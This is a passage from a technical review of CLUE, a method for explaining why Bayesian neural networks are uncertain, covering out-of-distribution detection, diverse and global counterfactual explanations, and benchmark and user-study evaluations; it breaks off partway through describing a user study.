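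BNNs can still be useful for this task. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five Bayesian and four non-Bayesian OOD scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With 5,000 training examples or fewer, the Bayesian scores did better than the non-Bayesian ones. CLUE's MNIST network was trained on 60,000 images, so it may not have this advantage. Doing better than an ordinary network is also a weak standard, because ordinary networks can be very confident on OOD inputs. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, gave pictures of clothing to an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.9% accuracy on digits. It often classified shirts as 8s with about 99% confidence, and it classified one pair of trousers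 as a 7 with 99.2% confidence.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that being uncertain and being out of distribution are different properties, so using one as a proxy for the other makes some errors unavoidable. They argue that modelling epistemic uncertainty doesn't fix this. In CLUE, an ambiguous digit and a letter can therefore have the same H and receive the same kind of explanation, even though such an explanation suits only the digit.

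### Why the VAE's likelihood is not a safe alarm

CLUE already has a VAE that models ordinary inputs, so one safeguard would be to flag any input x₀ with a low likelihood p(x₀) under the VAE. CLUE's search does not use this likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the alarm can fail badly. They trained generative models on one set of images and measured the likelihood of another. Their most detailed results are for Glow, a normalizing flow, which is a type of generative model that transforms inputs into codes reversibly and so gives exact likelihoods. They report these in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood:

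| Training data | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

The model trained on clothing gave digits a higher likelihood than clothing, by 1.125 bits per pixel, or about 880 bits per 784-pixel image. VAEs showed the same reversal on both pairs of datasets.

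But the effect is not symmetric. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) suggests that this is because simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods, whatever the training data, and proposes a score that corrects for complexity. If the same bias affects CLUE's MNIST model, the alarm might work for pictures of clothing but miss images simpler than a digit, such as a single short line.

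*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives a second reply, which is that the most likely input need not be a typical one. For example, the prior over CLUE's MNIST codes is densest at the origin, but hardly any codes drawn from it lie near there. The paper's test therefore compares an input's likelihood with the range the model normally gives, and treats unusually high values as suspect along with unusually low ones. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

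Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can give OOD images a high likelihood but never generate them. Likelihood is a probability density, so a region of high likelihood can hold little probability if its volume is tiny. In their three-dimensional example, most of the probability lies on a thin sheet and a small share δ lies along a thin line. If both have length σ and thickness ε, the density at the centre of the line is about δσ/ε times that of the sheet. With δ = 0.001, σ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the line has ten times the density but only a thousandth of the probability. Simple images resemble the line because they vary in fewer ways. Kamkari and colleagues therefore classify an input as in-distribution only if its likelihood and the model's intrinsic dimension around it are both high. Their method matched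 or beat the best existing results for the same generative models, but they developed it for flows and diffusion models, not VAEs.

Four of CLUE's five original datasets are tables, and likelihood is better at detecting anomalies in tables than in images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compared a flow's likelihood with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858. AUROC here is the probability that a normal record has a higher likelihood than an anomalous one. The paper cites an AUROC of only 0.064 for Glow at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers.

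They attribute the difference to tables having fewer and more weakly correlated features. Their definition of failure is lenient because it requires most other detectors to do clearly better. On one dataset, yeast, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that anomalies usually had the higher likelihood, but this did not count as a failure because many other detectors did equally badly. The flow also computes exact likelihoods, whereas a VAE approximates them, so a user of CLUE would still have to test the alarm on records known to be anomalous.

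### Explaining why an input is out of distribution

If the problem with the letter A is that it isn't a digit, an explanation could address that directly. In *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023) ask what would have to change for an OOD input to become in-distribution, and they make that change in two steps.

In their example, a classifier has learned to distinguish red triangles from blue circles and receives a purple hexagon. They call this input far-OOD because both its colour and its shape, which the classifier relies on, are unfamiliar. Changing the colour gives a blue hexagon, which is near-OOD because it resembles the training data in everything except the features that determine the class. Changing the shape then gives a blue circle.

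For tabular data, the procedure is as follows:

1. Use principal component analysis to describe each training record by its components along perpendicular directions.
2. Divide these components into a discriminative group, which predicts the class well, and a non-discriminative group, which predicts it poorly. If a larger discriminative group is only slightly better, choose the smaller one.
3. Fit Gaussian distributions to the training data, separately for the two groups.
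4. Change the OOD input by gradient steps that make its non-discriminative components more probable, then do the same for the discriminative ones, or the other way round.

The two stages minimize −log pₙ and −log p_d, the negative log-densities under the two fitted distributions. Gradient steps change the input's features directly, so the method needs neither a latent search nor a VAE. Because the components are perpendicular, one stage doesn't undo the other.

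Keshtmand and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem with two classes centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and OOD points around (0, 2). The inputs moved down to the level of the classes in one stage and sideways into a class in the other. They then used five medical and chemical datasets and treated part of each as OOD. They compared the method with three existing ways of generating counterfactuals, but not with CLUE. The table gives the best result among those three for each measure:

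| Dataset | Records treated as OOD | L1 change: two-step | L1 change: best rival | AUROC: two-step | AUROC: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | one grape variety | 11.8 | 8.8 | 0.860 | 0.994 |
| Diabetes | oldest quarter of patients | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.052 | 0.364 |
| Heart | angina during exercise | 8.9 | 10.5 | 0.382 | 0.384 |
| Thyroid | underactive thyroid | 3.6 | 9.7 | 0.312 | 0.686 |
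| Cardiotocography | one of three fetal states | 10.9 | 21.1 | 0.918 | 0.898 |

The two-step method made smaller changes on every dataset except Wine, although it has no distance penalty. The AUROC measures how often a real in-distribution record looks more familiar than a counterfactual. Keshtmand and colleagues treat lower values as a sign of more realistic counterfactuals, and report a clear advantage for the two-step method on Wine, Diabetes and Thyroid.

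This reading is doubtful for values below 0.5, the point at which counterfactuals and real records score equally well. At 0.052, the counterfactual looks more familiar than the real record in about 95% of comparisons, so the two are easy to tell apart. Gradient steps towards the peak of a density can produce records more average than almost any real patient. Such records are likely but not typical, a gap that also affects likelihood alarms. On Wine and Cardiotocography, the counterfactuals still look unfamiliar. The familiarity score also seems to use the same losses that the new method minimises, which would favour that method in the comparison.

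Keshtmand and colleagues also tested whether dividing into two groups matters. Using a single group led to larger changes on all five datasets and a higher AUROC on all but Thyroid. Omitting one of the two stages raised the AUROC on Wine, Diabetes and Thyroid. It made little difference on the other two datasets, where one stage alone sometimes gave a slightly lower AUROC than both stages together.

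Most of the change came from the discriminative stage. On Wine, that stage alone moved the records by 11.2, compared with 2.7 for the other stage. CLUE doesn't provide this breakdown. A letter in ordinary handwriting should need little change in style and a large change in shape, and the user could tell from a large discriminative step that the result is a replacement. But the method can't yet provide this breakdown for images, because it searches through combinations of components, and 20 components already have about a million subsets. Principal components also describe images poorly because they capture only linear patterns.

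### Checks and warnings for the user

A system that uses CLUE needs to check both the input and the counterfactual. Delaney and colleagues recommend trust scores, which need only the training data. The score is the distance from an input to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by its distance to the predicted class. In their experiment with digits and clothing, they also applied the local outlier factor, which flags inputs in regions where training examples are unusually sparse. The flagged images had a mean trust score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the rest.

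The local outlier factor is better than trust scores for checking CLUE's inputs because it doesn't depend on which class is closer. A trust score is 1 for a digit equally close to the 7s and the 9s, but also for a picture of trousers equally far from both.

A low trust score is more informative for the counterfactual, because a good counterfactual should clearly resemble one class. Delaney and colleagues generated counterfactuals for 107 misclassified digits. A method that uses an autoencoder to keep its changes realistic had the lowest mean trust score, 0.977, and its images were often blurry. Retrieving the nearest training image from another class scored 1.180. The autoencoder method changes pixels instead of searching a latent space, so the experiment did not test CLUE, but it shows that using an autoencoder doesn't guarantee a familiar result.

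Measuring the reconstruction gap is the check on the input that takes the least compute. CLUE already encodes the input, so the check adds only one pass through the decoder. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives an example in which it works. An autoencoder trained on MNIST reconstructed 10,000 test digits and one picture of a shoe, and its error was largest on the shoe.

The system should calculate the gap for every input, including those the model is confident about, and compare it with the gaps for ordinary inputs that the VAE did not see in training. It could, for example, show a warning when the gap exceeds the 99th percentile of those ordinary gaps, which would cause a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary inputs. If the model rejects 20% of inputs and all the false alarms fall among them, 5% of the explanations would carry a false warning. For tables, the system should also show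 the gap for each feature, because a total over 20 or more features can hide a large conflict between two entries.

When the gap between the input and its reconstruction is large, the user should see both images and a message that the input is unlike the training data. The system can still show the counterfactual, but should label it as a familiar replacement and not as the reason for the uncertainty. For the 7 with a pen mark, the difference between the two images would show the mark, which may be all the explanation the user needs. For the letter A, the warning is more useful than any counterfactual the search could find.

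A small gap between an input and its reconstruction, however, is not enough reason to report that the input is familiar. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched its latent space for strange images that it could reproduce. They found one that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Whether such failures occurred depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, so a detector that passes one set of tests may still miss other strange inputs.

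## How can one get several distinct explanations, or one for a whole group?

CLUE's loss usually has several minima, and a single search ends in only one of them. An unclear digit might become a clear 7 or a clear 9, and the 7 might or might not have a bar across its stem.

Antorán and colleagues used their noisy restarts to generate five CLUEs for each of 11 rejected MNIST digits. The CLUEs for one digit could belong to different classes, but all resembled the original. They chose a noise scale of 0.15 as a compromise between speed and variety.

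Ley and colleagues criticised such restarts for either staying in one limited region or straying too far. The first criticism is consistent with the small noise scale. The second is partly unfair, because they illustrate CLUE's restarts with a standard deviation of 1. That would put a typical start about 4.5 from the original code, much further than the published noise scale would. Still, only the distance penalty limits how far a CLUE search can go once it has begun. δ-CLUE sets a firm limit by confining searches to a ball, though many of them end at near-duplicates.

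### Rewarding a set for its diversity

To avoid the duplicates, Ley and colleagues propose ∇-CLUE (short for "diverse CLUE"), which optimises k codes together. It minimises

L(z₁, …, z_k) = (1/k) Σᵢ L(zᵢ) − λ_D D(z₁, …, z_k)

L(zᵢ) is CLUE's usual loss for one code, D measures the diversity of the set, and λ_D is the weight on diversity. The algorithm starts from k random codes in the ball and moves them all against the gradient of the combined loss. Like δ-CLUE, it keeps the codes inside the ball and discards counterfactuals that are still too uncertain, so the user may get fewer than k. The starting codes must differ, because identical codes would have identical gradients and end up as k copies of one explanation.

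For D, Ley and colleagues use a determinant that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, had introduced for counterfactuals of ordinary predictions. The first step is to fill a k × k matrix K with the similarity of each pair:

Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + d(zᵢ, zⱼ))

Here d is the distance between two codes, so every entry on the diagonal is 1. The diversity is D = det(K), which for two counterfactuals is

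D = 1 − 1/(1 + d)²

Two codes 0.1 apart score 0.17, and two codes 4 apart score 0.96. Increasing the distance from 4 to 5 adds only 0.012. The search therefore gets a much larger reward for separating near-duplicates than for moving distinct counterfactuals further apart.

With three or more counterfactuals, the determinant also reveals duplicates that the average pairwise distance can miss. Suppose two of three codes are identical and the third is 4 away from both. The average distance is 2.67, but the determinant is 0. If all three are instead 2 apart, the set has three different explanations rather than two, and the determinant rises to 0.74 even though the average falls to 2.

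Near-duplicates can make the determinant numerically unstable, so Mothilal and colleagues add small random numbers to the diagonal of K. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) still uses the determinant but adds a constant 0.000001 to the diagonal instead.

Ley and colleagues also consider five other measures:

| Measure | What raises the score | Weakness |
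|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | counterfactuals far from each other | can miss duplicates |
| Coverage | large increases and decreases in each feature | one black and one white image get the top score on MNIST |
| Prediction coverage | a confident example of each class | needs at least as many counterfactuals as classes for a full score |
| Distinct labels | more predicted classes in the set | stops rising once every class appears |
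| Entropy of labels | an even spread over the classes | says little when there are only two classes |

Sets can also score higher on the last three measures by including irrelevant classes. For a digit that could be a 7 or a 9, a set containing all ten digits would score higher than one with several kinds of 7 and 9, though a clear 0 doesn't help explain the ambiguity. The ball and the distance penalty have to exclude such counterfactuals.

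### What the diversity reward achieved

Ley and colleagues tested ∇-CLUE on MNIST and Credit with k = 10, using the eight most uncertain inputs from each dataset. They optimised the determinant in latent space, gradually raising λ_D from zero, and also scored the results with the other diversity measures. Diversity rose steadily by almost every measure. Average uncertainty also rose, but only a little compared with the gain in diversity. ∇-CLUE needed fewer counterfactuals than δ-CLUE to reach the same diversity.

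Agreement among the measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them reward some form of distance. People may not see the counterfactuals as different explanations, and Ley and colleagues suggest an experiment to find which measure best matches human judgement. In the published version of the paper, they also call for repeated runs with different random seeds. Sixteen inputs, all selected for their extreme uncertainty, are a small sample for choosing λ_D.

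A simpler alternative is to diversify only the starting codes and then search from each one without a diversity reward. Ley and colleagues spread out the starting codes with gradient steps and found that the final sets also became more diverse. Too many steps pushed the codes as far apart as the ball allowed, which could make the resulting CLUEs more uncertain. They suspect that well-chosen starts followed by plain δ-CLUE might match ∇-CLUE's diversity with better individual explanations, but they left a full comparison to future work.

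### Adding explanations one at a time

∇-CLUE can also build the set one counterfactual at a time, which suits a user who asks for another explanation after seeing the first. However, the printed objective for the next code z has the wrong sign. Both the preprint and the published version of the paper add the diversity term λ_D D to the loss, and minimising that sum would favour duplicates. With λ_D = 1, a new code identical to an earlier one would add nothing to the loss, while one at distance 4 would add 0.96.

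The appendix describes the opposite behaviour. There, earlier CLUEs act like hills in the loss and push the new search away. The form consistent with this description, and with the joint objective, is

L(z) = H(y | g(z)) + d(g(z), x₀) − λ_D D(Z ∪ {z})

where Z is the set of codes found so far and g is the decoder.

Even with the right sign, λ_D may need adjusting as the set grows, because the determinant shrinks. If every two codes are 4 apart, the determinant is 0.96 for two codes, 0.90 for three and 0.38 for ten.

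Ley and colleagues tried replacing the determinant with a simple penalty, λ_D divided by the distance to each earlier code. They generated 100 CLUEs for each of eight digits. Raising λ_D reduced diversity, and δ-CLUE also did better on uncertainty and distance. The penalty seemed to push solutions towards the centre of the ball. Ley and colleagues note that the result might differ for smaller sets, such as ten CLUEs. Until someone tests that, the evidence favours the joint version.

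### When a user can change only some features

Mothilal and colleagues want diverse counterfactuals because any single one may require a change the person cannot make. A rejected loan applicant cannot become younger but may be able to borrow less. Ley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to uncertainty. Suppose 30% of the possible CLUEs for a patient leave age and sex unchanged. The chance of getting at least one of these is 30% with a single CLUE and 97% with ten independent CLUEs, but it stays close to 30% if the ten are near-duplicates.

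When a prediction is uncertain, checking an input value is often more useful than trying to change it. A doctor cannot change a patient's age but can repeat a blood test, so a CLUE that keeps the age fixed and changes the test result suggests repeating the test. The change in the CLUE is not evidence that the original result was wrong, or that treating the patient to change the value would help.

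A diverse set of explanations may still contain none that respects the user's limits. Mothilal and colleagues let users specify which features may change and within what ranges, such as an income of no more than 200,000. CLUE can't hold a feature fixed so easily, because its decoder produces all the features from one latent code. A system could discard CLUEs that change a patient's age, or give age a much larger weight in the distance penalty, but neither would help if the VAE already alters the age during reconstruction.

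Some evidence suggests that sets of counterfactuals are informative. Mothilal and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on the counterfactuals, as a stand-in for a person extrapolating from them. It predicted the original model's behaviour near the input about as accurately as LIME, a feature-importance method designed for that purpose. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) cites an experiment in which several explanations improved people's comprehension and satisfaction on a classification task. Both results concern explanations of predictions rather than of uncertainty, so they support showing a set of counterfactuals more than they support ∇-CLUE itself.

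### One shift for a whole group

A developer who wants to know why a model is uncertain about thousands of inputs has too many explanations to read. Ley and colleagues propose GLAM-CLUE (global amortised CLUE) for this case. "Amortised" means the method does the computationally intensive optimisation once, during training, and reuses the result for new inputs.

For each group, such as the digit 4, the method divides the training examples into those the BNN is certain about and those it is uncertain about. It then learns a single latent shift θ that moves the uncertain examples towards the certain ones. To explain a new uncertain 4, it encodes the digit, adds θ to the code and decodes the result. The training loss is

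λ_θ ‖θ‖₁ + (1/N) Σ_z min_x ‖g(z + θ) − x‖²

The sum runs over the codes z of the N uncertain examples, and the minimum over the certain examples x. Each shifted example therefore only has to resemble its nearest certain neighbour. The first term keeps the shift small, so a larger λ_θ gives counterfactuals closer to the originals but more uncertain. Training starts with θ equal to the difference between the average codes of the two groups.

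This loss does not include H, so the BNN affects the shift only by determining which examples count as certain or uncertain. Two networks that divide the training data the same way would give the same θ, even if one remained uncertain about the shifted digits. A system therefore has to run each result through the BNN to check that the BNN's uncertainty is below the threshold.

Ley and colleagues trained three versions for uncertain 4s. The first used certain 4s from the training data as targets. The other two used CLUEs of the uncertain 4s, generated with a distance weight of 0 or 0.03. Both did better than the first, and the version with a weight of 0.03 did best. This is plausible because a CLUE is a confident version of one particular digit, while the nearest certain training example may also differ from that digit in slant or thickness. But the comparison scored each counterfactual by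 its uncertainty plus 0.03 times its distance, the same combination that was minimised to generate the best version's training targets.

GLAM-CLUE also had a better average score, with less variation, than four simple alternatives. Two of these added the difference between the group averages to either the pixels or the latent code. The other two retrieved the nearest training example that the model was certain about, by pixel distance or latent distance. All four lowered the uncertainty but changed the digits much more than GLAM-CLUE did.

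### How much time it saves

The main results for the digit 4 are as follows:

| | CLUE | GLAM-CLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time per explanation | 4.68 seconds | 0.024 seconds |
| Training time | none | 17.6 seconds |
| Uncertain 4s still classified as 4 | 87% | 98% |

GLAM-CLUE was almost 200 times faster per explanation than CLUE on MNIST and 186 times faster on Credit. The time saved makes up for the training time by the fourth explanation. If the method trains on CLUEs, however, it must first generate one for each uncertain training example, at 4.68 seconds each. The best version then saves time only if it explains a few more new digits than it used in training.

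These timings depend heavily on the hardware and the BNN, whose uncertainty calculation takes most of the time. CLUE took only about 0.027 seconds per digit in Antorán Cabiscol's batch run on a graphics processor. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but CLUE is not necessarily slow when it processes many inputs at once.

The 98% figure is also less impressive because GLAM-CLUE trains its shift to produce 4s, whereas CLUE accepts any class that the BNN is confident about. If an uncertain 4 could equally be a 9, turning it into a 9 is a legitimate explanation, but a shift from 4s to 4s doesn't show it. GLAM-CLUE allows shifts between classes, so a user could see both outcomes, but the experiments tested only shifts within a class.

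Choosing a shift requires knowing the digit's group, but the class of an uncertain digit is in doubt. Ley and colleagues suggest trying every combination of classes and keeping the best result, or trying only the classes to which the model assigns the highest probability. Trying ten shifts, one for each digit, would take about 0.24 seconds. Trying all 100 combinations of starting and final class would take 2.4 seconds, about half as long as one CLUE, but would require training 100 shifts.

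### Where a single shift falls short

A fixed shift moves every input in a group by the same amount in latent space, although some inputs need to move further than others. In a one-dimensional example, suppose the decoder leaves codes unchanged, the model is confident from 5 upwards, and the only certain training example is at 5. Two uncertain inputs are at 1 and 4. Without a penalty on θ, the training loss is lowest for a shift of 2.5, which moves them to 3.5 and 6.5. The first is still uncertain, and the second has moved 1.5 too far. A shift of 4 would make the model confident about both, but the inputs only need to move 4 and 1, an average of 2.5.

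Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, criticise GLAM-CLUE for this lack of scaling, and for aiming at training data instead of the model's decision boundary. (Dan Ley is the first author of both papers.) Their method, which explains class changes, keeps one direction for the group but chooses a separate distance for each input:

x′ = x + k v

Here v is the shared direction and k is the smallest multiple that changes the prediction for x. The method finds v by testing many random directions of the same length and keeping the one that changes the most predictions.

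With a neural network trained on Credit, one direction changed 98.5% of the unfavourable predictions and took 3.6 seconds to calculate. A rival method based on if-then rules changed 7% after more than two hours. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni also asked machine-learning practitioners to look for bias in two models and analysed 16 responses, eight for each method. Of the eight who used GLOBE-CE, seven correctly described the bias in one model and four in the other. None of those who used the rival method correctly described the bias in either model.

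GLAM-CLUE could adopt the same idea by moving each code along θ only until H falls below the rejection threshold. This would take a few extra runs of the BNN per input, but the result would then depend on the model's actual uncertainty. Keeping the shift in latent space would still be useful, because GLOBE-CE changes the input directly and has no generative model to keep its results realistic.

Scaling doesn't help when inputs need to move in different directions. For example, some uncertain 4s may look like 9s because the top is nearly closed, while others may look like 1s because a stroke is faint. Ley, Bhatt and Weller suggest dividing such a group into clusters and learning a shift for each. In early trials on the Synbols images, adding the difference between group averages gave almost incoherent results. They think this happened because the symbols' dark and light backgrounds cancel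 out in the average. A neural network could replace the shift and treat each input differently, as single-pass generators such as the one by Duell and colleagues do for class changes. The whole group would then no longer have one explanation.

Later work on class changes suggests that simple structure in a latent space can help produce one explanation for a whole group or several for one input. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, found directions in the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder that can reverse a classifier's decision across an entire image dataset. Finding such a direction took only one image. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, trained a VAE in which each class has several typical codes, and followed a path from the input's code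 to each of them. This gives several explanations per input and avoids assuming that every member of a class should move in the same way.

Even when one shift works for a group, it may be hard to interpret. For MNIST, θ is a list of 20 latent numbers, and adding it to two different codes can change different pixels. A developer would have to decode the shift for several examples to see what the changes have in common. Ley, Bhatt and Weller didn't test whether people can do this.

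The closest evidence from people is a controlled study with 207 participants in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023). Participants learned to predict an AI system's decisions about people's incomes from counterfactuals that either varied from person to person or used the same values for similar people. In the second case, for example, three people who worked 43, 40 and 22 hours a week would all have earned over $50,000 if they had worked 50. These group explanations modestly improved understanding. But they give everyone the same target value, which requires changes of 7, 10 and 28 hours, while GLAM-CLUE gives everyone the same latent shift, which is much harder to state in words.

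## How well did CLUE do in tests with simulated data and with people?

A drop in a model's own uncertainty is weak evidence that a counterfactual has explained anything, because adversarial noise can produce the same drop. A stricter test is to check whether the counterfactual really is less ambiguous than the original, which requires knowing the true probability of each label for any input. Real datasets don't include these probabilities, so Antorán and colleagues created artificial datasets for which they could calculate them. They also tested whether CLUEs help people predict when a model will be certain.

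### Artificial data with a known truth

The artificial data come from a variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning (VAEAC), a kind of VAE that can fill in any missing features of an input from the others. Antorán and colleagues train it on inputs and labels together, so it can also give the probability of each label for an input. They then treat its probabilities as the truth. The test has four steps:

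1. Train the VAEAC on a real dataset to get a joint distribution of inputs and labels, p_gt(x, y), where "gt" stands for ground truth.
2. Draw artificial examples from this distribution and train a BNN and CLUE's auxiliary VAE on them.
3. Draw more artificial inputs and generate counterfactuals for those that make the BNN uncertain.
4. Use the VAEAC to score the counterfactuals.

For aleatoric uncertainty, the score is the average drop in true uncertainty from the original x₀ to the counterfactual x_c:

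ΔH_gt = H_gt(y | x₀) − H_gt(y | x_c)

If a digit is truly 50% likely to be a 7 and 50% likely to be a 9, and its counterfactual is truly 95% likely to be a 7, the drop in true uncertainty is 0.49 nats. If the counterfactual is the same ambiguous digit with adversarial noise added, the drop should be close to zero, however confident the BNN has become.

Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the BNN, so the VAEAC can't measure it directly. Antorán and colleagues instead measure how much the BNN's prediction error falls, taking the VAEAC's most probable label as the right answer. For classification, this measure mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A BNN that had learned the true label probabilities perfectly would still give the ambiguous digit equal probabilities for 7 and 9, and its cross-entropy error would be 0.693. Changing the digit into a clear 7 would remove most of that error,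 although none of the uncertainty was epistemic. Regression largely avoids the problem because the error compares two predicted values and leaves out the noise around them.

### The baselines and the knee-point score

Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with local sensitivity analysis, the single gradient step on the input, and with a stronger baseline called U-FIDO. They built U-FIDO from FIDO, a method by Chang and colleagues that explains predictions by replacing parts of the input. U-FIDO keeps some features exactly as they are and replaces the others with the values that a VAEAC expects given the kept ones. For the employee aged 22 with 30 years of service, it could keep the age and replace the length of service with the average for people of 22. The counterfactual is

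x_c(b) = b ⊙ x₀ + (1 − b) ⊙ E[replaced features | kept features]

Here b is a list with a 1 for each kept feature and a 0 for each replaced one, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. U-FIDO learns a probability of keeping each feature, by minimising the expected uncertainty plus a penalty with weight λ_b. (The printed penalty, λ_b‖b‖₁, counts the kept features. Taken literally, it would encourage U-FIDO to replace everything, so it presumably should count the replaced ones.)

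All three methods have a setting that trades uncertainty against distance: the step size η for sensitivity analysis, λₓ for CLUE and λ_b for U-FIDO. Antorán and colleagues ran each method with a range of settings and scored it at its knee-point, the setting that comes closest to removing all the uncertainty without changing the input. Let u be the uncertainty removed, as a share of the most that CLUE or U-FIDO removed at any setting, and let v be the L1 distance as a share of the largest distance for either method. The score is then

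K = √(((1 − u)² + v²) / 2)

The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. A method that removes 75% of the maximum uncertainty at 20% of the maximum distance scores 0.23. A method that leaves the input unchanged has u = 0 and v = 0, so it scores 0.71, and a useful method has to score well below that.

### Results on the artificial data

The knee-point scores are as follows, with the number of input features in brackets and lower scores better:

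| Dataset | Uncertainty | Sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (4) | epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | **0.36** |
| | aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | **0.51** |
| COMPAS (7) | epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | aleatoric | **0.13** | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Wine (11) | epistemic | 0.69 | **0.01** | 0.22 |
| | aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | **0.02** |
| Credit (23) | epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | **0.45** |
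| | aleatoric | 0.50 | **0.29** | 0.63 |
| MNIST (784) | epistemic | 0.66 | **0.26** | 0.38 |
| | aleatoric | 0.68 | **0.27** | 0.50 |

CLUE and U-FIDO each have the best score in four of the ten comparisons. CLUE does best on images, where it removes more of the true uncertainty than U-FIDO but always changes the digit more. U-FIDO does best on LSAT, which has only four features. Antorán and colleagues explain that U-FIDO benefits from being able to leave features untouched, but that its results vary more as the number of features grows. They suspect that CLUE is less sensitive to the number of features because it searches a latent space.

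Sensitivity analysis scores close to 0.71 on MNIST, so the gradient step barely reduces the true uncertainty there, although it can sharply lower the BNN's. It beats the other methods only on COMPAS, for aleatoric uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the dataset, in which two features are enough for accurate predictions. For epistemic uncertainty on COMPAS, no method does better than leaving the input unchanged.

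These scores are somewhat optimistic for all three methods, because finding the knee-point requires the true uncertainty. Someone tuning CLUE on real data wouldn't have it and might choose a worse setting.

In a second version of the test, Antorán and colleagues replaced distance with the drop in log-likelihood under the VAEAC, which penalises counterfactuals that are less realistic than the original. CLUE did better in this version, with the best score in six of the ten comparisons. U-FIDO was best in three, and all three methods tied in the other. The paper's text reports eight wins for CLUE, but its table shows only six, or seven counting the tie. On MNIST, CLUE scored 0.27 for epistemic and 0.15 for aleatoric uncertainty, compared with 0.45 and 0.52 for U-FIDO.

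### Does the test favour methods that use a VAE?

The ground truth in this test is a VAE, with a second stage to make its samples cleaner, so CLUE might do well because it searches a similar model. Antorán and colleagues reply that VAEs are flexible enough to leave little structure for CLUE to exploit. They also point out that the true uncertainty depends only on how labels relate to inputs, which CLUE's VAE never learns, and that U-FIDO would benefit from any such bias too.

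The reply about U-FIDO doesn't apply to sensitivity analysis, which uses no generative model. U-FIDO may also benefit less than CLUE, because it uses its generative model only to fill in features, while every CLUE is an output of the VAE's decoder. CLUE's VAE also has the same number of latent dimensions as the first stage of the model that generated the data (20 for MNIST), whereas nobody knows the right number for real data. Antorán and colleagues note that CLUE's lead over U-FIDO is largest in the likelihood version, which depends most on the VAEAC. They present this as reassuring, but a bias towards CLUE would produce the same pattern.

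They also repeated the comparison on real data. Without a known truth, they measured the drop in the BNN's own uncertainty and the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest training example:

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed: sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO | Distance to training data: sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 0.003 | 0.092 | 0.077 | 0.482 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
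| COMPAS | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 7.975 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| Wine | 0.481 | 1.409 | 1.307 | 3.317 | 1.274 | 1.223 |
| Credit | 0.224 | 0.147 | 0.017 | 0.770 | 1.025 | 1.863 |
| MNIST | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.409 | 6.903 | 4.374 | 4.887 |

The MNIST results agree with the simulation. CLUE removed the most uncertainty and stayed closest to the training data. The sensitivity step lowered the BNN's entropy almost as much, but moved the digits much further from real ones.

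The simulated and real-data results agree less elsewhere. On LSAT, U-FIDO clearly won in the main simulation, but CLUE was slightly ahead on the real data. Sensitivity analysis won only on COMPAS, where its counterfactuals for the real data were about a hundred times further from the training data than CLUE's. CLUE removed only 0.014 nats of uncertainty on average on COMPAS, so many of its counterfactuals there probably stayed above the rejection threshold of 0.2.

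The Credit dataset gives CLUE the weakest support, because sensitivity analysis both removed more uncertainty and stayed closer to the training data. Antorán and colleagues also report the uncertainty removed per unit of distance, and CLUE scores higher on this measure, 0.293 to 0.121. But they calculated the ratio for each input before averaging, so a few counterfactuals very close to a training example can dominate the result. Dividing the averages in the table gives 0.14 for CLUE and 0.29 for sensitivity analysis. The real-data results therefore support the simulation results more for images than for tabular data.

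### Can people predict when the model will be certain?

In the main user study, participants saw two examples from LSAT or COMPAS, one the BNN was uncertain about and one it was certain about. They then predicted whether the BNN would be certain about a third example, the test point. In one COMPAS question, the uncertain example was a man under 25 with one prior conviction, and the certain example was a man under 25 with none.

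Four groups answered the same questions with the same uncertain examples. Only the certain example differed:

- For one group, it was a random certain point from the test set.
- For another, it was a counterfactual from local sensitivity analysis.
- For another, it was a CLUE.
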